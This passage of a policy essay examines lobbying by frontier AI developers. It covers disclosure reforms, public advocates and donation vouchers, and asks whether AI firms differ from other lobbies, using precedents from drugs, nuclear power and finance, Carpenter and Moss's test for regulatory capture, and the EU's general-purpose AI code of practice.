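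Faster disclosure is practical. Canadian lobbyists report many of their conversations with senior officials by the middle of the following month and name the official. Irish lobbyists report three times a year and must state the result they wanted as well as whom they contacted. American federal reports rarely include these details. Rules like Canada's or Ireland's would have made public which offices received Anthropic's draft bill, but not the bill's wording.

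Posting the submissions themselves would reveal the wording. The US Federal Communications Commission already requires something similar. In many of its proceedings, anyone who makes a case to officials in private must generally file a public summary within two business days. Congress could require the same for draft bills. Well-staffed opponents would benefit most, so this would do more to reduce secrecy than unequal influence.

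The most direct way to help groups that can't organise is to give them a public advocate. Many American states employ consumer advocates, and California also makes utilities pay the costs of outside groups that contribute substantially to its utility commission's decisions. In 2010, members of the European Parliament complained that nobody was answering the banks' lobbyists, and the advocacy group Finance Watch began work the next year with EU money. An advocate for people at risk from AI could work the same way. It would need a secure budget, because a government could otherwise cut its funding to punish it for being awkward.

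Vouchers give citizens public money to donate. Seattle has sent eligible residents four $25 vouchers for local elections since 2017. The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen estimated that the vouchers increased the number of donors by about 350 percent. Companies could still spend money on the elections. Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's PAC for the 2019 council elections, though most of the candidates the PAC supported lost. Chiara Destri, also writing in the volume by Bennett and colleagues, favours vouchers partly because they could make parties more democratic internally.

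Estlund's version would make large spenders pay for other people's input. With a 50 percent surcharge, a company that gave an advocacy group $40 million would pay another $20 million, enough to give 800,000 people $25 each. The company would still have far more influence than any one of them, but every large donation would also help other people take part in the debate.

Limits on political spending go furthest towards equality but face the strongest objection. The Brennan Center for Justice, which favours reform, acknowledges that money enables speech and that restricting spending can restrict expression. Law & Liberty's *The Case for More Money in Politics* questions whether a democracy should regulate how people form political opinions at all, even in the name of equality. *Campaign-Finance Law, the State of Nature, and the Nirvana Fallacy*, published on the same site, replies that large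 fortunes depend on state laws and protections, so an unregulated system isn't a natural state of freedom.

American courts have largely favoured free speech over equal influence. New America's *Political Opportunity* (2015) explains that they accept limits on donations to candidates to prevent corruption, but not to promote political equality. The legal scholar Richard Hasen wants them to recognise an interest in "equality of inputs", according to The New Rambler's *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform*. Canada's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2004, when it upheld limits on election advertising by outside groups.

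The free-speech objection is strongest against a limit on what lobbyists may tell officials, because officials and voters would lose information. It is weaker against a high cap on repeated advertisements. But politicians in office would write the cap and might set it low enough to protect themselves from challengers. Brazil's experience is somewhat reassuring, because after it introduced limits on candidates' spending in 2016, economists found that stricter limits attracted more candidates and made mayors less likely to win re-election.

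Another worry is that if election spending were limited, companies would move the money to lobbying. *The Market for Political Influence* examined the reverse change, when *Citizens United* ended bans on corporate election spending in 23 states. Companies did not lobby less once they could spend on campaigns, but they shifted their lobbying towards issues that complemented the campaigns. This suggests companies use the two together, so a limit on election spending might not increase lobbying, but it probably wouldn't reduce it either.

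Parvin doubts that legal reform can achieve much, because lobbies already influence the institutions that would have to pass it. Only 17 political systems had lobbying laws in 2017. His doubt is reasonable, but reformers can sometimes bypass a legislature. Seattle's voters adopted the voucher scheme by ballot measure in 2015.

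## Whether frontier AI developers are a special case

Premise 4 is that frontier AI developers do not differ from other lobbies in a way that matters. Dickinson broadly agrees, writing that "fraud is still fraud" whatever the technology. Critics point to five differences: developers' private knowledge of their models, the chance of harm that no later law could repair, governments' reliance on the companies, how quickly the technology advances, and the companies' habit of warning about their own product while asking to shape its rules.

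Each difference has a rough precedent in another industry. These precedents give premise 4 only limited support, because governments often imposed special duties on those industries. Drug companies, for example, can't sell a new product without official approval.

### Knowledge of unreleased models

A frontier developer knows more than outsiders do about a model it has trained but not released, much as a drug company sees its trial results before anyone else and a bank knows which of its loans are going bad. Dickinson writes that officials lack technical staff, and that even expert staff would not know how companies adjust their systems in use and weigh the trade-offs.

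Drug regulation suggests that governments can manage this problem. An American company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so the agency's reviewers see the trial data. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite drug regulation as a case where the information regulation produces outweighs the difficulty of a complex subject.

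Finance is less encouraging. Before the 2008 crisis, credit rating agencies were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated, which gave them a reason to rate generously. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, see a similar risk in AI testing, where the companies help fund the outside researchers who develop the tests.

According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration discussed in 2026 having the government review powerful AI models before release, an idea its officials had once mocked. This would be closer to how drugs are regulated. A working group of officials and technology executives would examine possible procedures, so the companies might help design the process for reviewing their own models.

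Drug companies lobby an agency that already has their trial data, while AI developers often lobby over whether any agency should have comparable data at all. This gives AI developers an advantage that most lobbies lack, though it would shrink if officials could demand the test results.

### Harm that a later law can't repair

Democracies can tolerate some bad lobbying because they can repeal bad laws. Suppose a weak safety rule costs the public $100 million a year in ordinary accidents, and legislators take three years to fix it, for a total of $300 million. If the rule also adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage, it adds about $3 billion of expected damage over those three years, ten times the cost of the ordinary accidents. Repealing the rule after such an accident would not undo the damage.

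Nuclear power is the obvious comparison. Reactor operators also lobby, but they must hold licences and let inspectors into their plants. An American law of 1957 limits their liability for accidents, so the public bears part of the risk of the largest ones. An AI developer that lobbies for a cap on damages is asking for similar protection without being subject to similar inspections.

AI may be harder to contain than a nuclear reactor, which stays in one place. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall the copies.

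Overcautious rules can do lasting harm too. If slow licensing delays a medicine that AI would have helped to find, repealing the rules won't bring back the patients who died waiting. Countries that rejected nuclear reactors often burned coal instead, and the smoke killed people. So the possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to scrutinise lobbying for strict rules as well as weak ones. How much scrutiny each deserves depends on the size of the possible losses, and developers supply many of the estimates of those losses.

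### Governments that need the companies

Governments hesitate to punish arms makers because they need the weapons and the jobs. The political scientist Charles Thibout sees something similar in AI. He told AFP that political leaders like to be seen with the industry's best-known figures, partly because they hope to win investment for their regions (TechCentral.ie, *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, 2026). He also pointed to the close ties between President Macron and Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral.

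A government can still hurt a supplier it depends on. In 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on March 26 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in the dispute, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The dispute was partly about whether the military should use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. A developer with a large defence contract may therefore be less free to press for limits on military AI than one without.

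Officials may also drop safety rules without much persuasion. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes the belief that removing safeguards will make a country secure by helping it dominate AI, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks the resulting race makes every country less safe. If many officials already believe in the Regulation Sacrifice, a lobbyist who warns them about China is telling them what they already think, and it is hard to tell who influenced whom.

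This is the least distinctive of the five differences. Governments rescued large banks in 2008 because whole economies depended on them, and those banks lobbied over the rules that followed.

### Rules that officials write before they understand the subject

Public rule-making is much slower than progress in AI, according to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. If an agency takes two years to write a rule and developers release a new generation of models every six months, the rule will take effect four generations after the models it was written for.

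An agency that can't keep up with an industry may let companies check their own products. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new planes. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved. The temptation to delegate is probably stronger in AI, because AI systems change faster than aircraft designs, which last for decades.

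Companies can also use the pace of change to argue for waiting. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which called the young science of AI risk "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point in 2023. Yew and Judge object that companies describe safety tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support binding law. They don't argue that the tests are necessarily ineffective.

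Those two claims are compatible, because a test may be good enough for a company that can revise it next week but not for a statute that will last ten years. But companies can always make this argument, because there will always be a newer model that nobody has fully learned to test.

Governments could set up institutions for making rules before they decide what the rules should be. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registration of frontier models as one example. Officials could start a register without agreeing on what counts as a safe model. Dickinson draws nearly the opposite conclusion from officials' ignorance and would leave most questions to courts applying general law. Courts adapt, but they usually act after someone has been harmed, so they are little use against the accidents that worry people most.

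### Companies that warn about their own product

Margarida Silva, who works for a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, told AFP that AI companies are following the playbook of the oil and tobacco industries. Tobacco companies, however, spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer, while the leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe.

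DuPont may be a better comparison. It was the largest maker of CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, and for years it resisted limits on them. In 1986 it began to support an international limit, while also working on substitutes it could sell. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol the following year. DuPont stood to gain from it, but it was still a good rule, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

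The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, but doubts that lobbying by AI companies would be the main problem. It argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens would also lobby the regulator, it argues, which might end up protecting them from AI.

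A developer that has told legislators its product might kill large numbers of people can't plead ignorance if it does. Warnings also earn the developer trust, because people tend to believe statements that seem to go against the speaker's interest. Officials then invite the developer to help.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* presents the US government's August 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that officials had accepted the industry's expertise on safety. Large parts of the industry then fought SB 1047. This criticism is fair to OpenAI, which signed an agreement and opposed the bill, but less fair to Anthropic, which cautiously supported the amended version.

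### What would prove capture

Some of these differences could make AI rules easier to capture. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that the field has "enormous potential" for capture, and Dickinson cites Metcalf's reasons: rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources. But this potential doesn't show that AI companies have captured their regulators.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out what an accuser would have to show. They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. A claim of capture therefore needs three things:

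1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A rule that matches what a company wanted doesn't prove that the company's lobbying produced it. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act. Yew and Judge report that the final Act exempts open-source systems, except those that are high-risk or that fall under its bans or transparency duties. Google may have persuaded officials, but university researchers or small developers may have done so instead, or officials may have thought the exemption sensible from the start.

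Regulatory capture is easy to misjudge. In 1927 America's new Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Scholars came to treat this as a classic case of capture, but Moss and Carpenter describe a re-examination that found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

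New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture "exceptionally demanding", because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the airline business, comes closest of any American case to meeting their standard, and even there they find the proof incomplete. If such a famous case doesn't quite meet the standard, a failure to prove capture in AI tells us little about whether it has happened. The standard suits an accusation of capture, but a legislature doesn't have to meet it if it only wants companies to disclose more about their lobbying.

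Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety law's benefits exceed its costs by $6 billion. If lobbying reduces that gain by $3 billion, the law still does $3 billion of good, and Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture. If lobbying reduces it by $7 billion, the public would be $1 billion better off without the law. This is strong capture, and it justifies abolishing the law or starting again. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare, and they think companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they use it to keep competitors out.

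### What studies of AI policy have found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is based on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts described the industry setting the agenda in 15 interviews, advocating directly in 13, and influencing academics in 10.

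Most of the experts interviewed did not think the industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that shut out competitors. The interviews also show how hard it is to define the public interest in AI. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. A rule that gave up some innovation for safety would serve the public interest according to some experts' goals and go against it according to others'.

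In June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues published *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify its causes, so the 249 instances are not a count of captured policies.

Lobbying is one of the 27 mechanisms, so a company that lobbied for an excellent rule would add to the total. Two of the most common mechanisms were disregarding existing laws and misinterpreting them, which may be serious misconduct but need not change policy. The results also depended on which articles were included. The researchers chose 25 for their relevance to the subject and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three global AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the Reuters articles.

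Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on, so the final figures are more reliable than those counts suggest. Still, deciding which categories fit an article takes a lot of judgement.

The list is still a useful guide to where an investigator should look. Yew and Judge's examples are useful in the same way, because they show companies making arguments that suited them, but they mostly don't trace those arguments to a rule. All this work provides much stronger evidence of what the industry did than of whether policy changed as a result. The same is true of Tran and colleagues' study of public comments, which found little sign of information capture.

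### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a fuller test. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do so. Signing is voluntary, but a weak code would still matter because the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

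Independent experts wrote the code in several drafts, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Birhane and colleagues, citing critics of the process, say each stage weakened the code until human rights protections became optional.

The public interest is fairly easy to state here because the Act's declared purpose includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

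The shift in policy is less clear. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks that developers might consider. The final code directs developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but it names only four that all of them must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This is weaker than the early drafts, but weakening a draft doesn't necessarily harm the public interest, and the drafters may have had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants.

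The industry's lobbying is easier to show than its effect. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in 2025 that developers had attended workshops with the drafters that other participants had not. The companies say the code asked for more than the law did, and Meta gave this as a reason for refusing to sign even the final version.

Pressure also came from Washington. In February 2025 Vice President Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris, and the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on AI liability. Verfassungsblog (2025) asked whether the Commission was following the American agenda. If it was, industry could still be part of the cause, because the same companies also lobby in Washington.

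The code's voluntary form may have shaped its content as much as any meeting did. The drafters needed signatures, so they had a reason to avoid terms that would drive the largest developers away, whether or not any developer threatened to leave. Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture requires deliberate action by the industry, so it would not cover concessions the drafters made without being asked.

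Capture is therefore plausible here but unproved. Records of what developers asked for in the workshops, and of why the drafters changed the text, would help settle the question. Even if those records showed capture, it would probably be weak, because companies that signed the code still accepted detailed safety commitments.

The AI Act's later delay is a useful comparison. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, both for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission let the duties for general-purpose models take effect that August. In November it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, and that delay became law in 2026.

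The companies had asked for both delays and got only one, so their letter alone can't explain the outcome. The code of practice was ready, while the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. A critic could reply that the industry may have contributed to the lateness, since companies have many representatives on the committees that write the standards. Still, the delay helped frontier developers less than it helped businesses that sell or use high-risk systems, because the main duties on frontier models had already begun.

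### Which differences call for stricter duties

Private knowledge, irreversible harm and public warnings each justify asking more of frontier developers than of an ordinary lobby, especially in combination. A frontier developer may have a secret product that it believes could kill thousands of people. A nuclear operator could also cause a disaster, but inspectors know its plant, and a video game company's secret products could not cause deaths on that scale.

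| Difference | Who else has it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge of models | Drug makers, banks | Give officials the test results behind any claim made in lobbying, including the bad ones |
| Harm beyond repair | Nuclear operators, some biological laboratories | Publish the risk estimate behind a request for a looser or stricter rule |
| Warnings about the product | Few others | Give the same estimate to officials, investors and the public |
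| Governments' reliance | Arms makers, large banks | Keep the officials who buy from a company apart from those who regulate it |
| Speed of change | Many technology companies | Say what evidence would be enough to end a delay the company asks for |

The duties in the first three rows apply whether a developer lobbies for or against regulation. If Anthropic asks for a speed limit on AI research because of a danger it has seen in its own models, it should show officials the evidence. If OpenAI says a state law is unnecessary because its tests already catch the danger, it should give officials the tests. Some results would help criminals or competitors, so a developer could reasonably share those with officials in confidence and publish a summary.

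Reliance and speed are problems with many powerful industries, and it is mostly up to governments to solve them. The American agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling, the Minerals Management Service, both collected the government's oil revenue and policed the rigs' safety. Moss and Carpenter note that voters and elected legislators had also pushed it to favour the industry. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Similarly, a defence ministry that buys a developer's models should not also decide whether they are safe to release. Moss and Carpenter also suggest that agencies appoint "devil's advocates" to argue against the view their staff have come to share with the industry. This would be useful where officials learn most of what they know about AI from the companies.

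None of this justifies stricter duties for everyone who lobbies on AI. TechCentral.ie, citing the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI issues in 2025. Most of them can't have worked for the few companies that train frontier models. A hospital group that asks Congress about billing software has no secret model and has not warned of a catastrophe. Premise 4 also holds for much of what frontier developers ask for. Lobbying by OpenAI or Google over the tax treatment of a data centre needs no more scrutiny than a carmaker's request for the same tax break on a factory.
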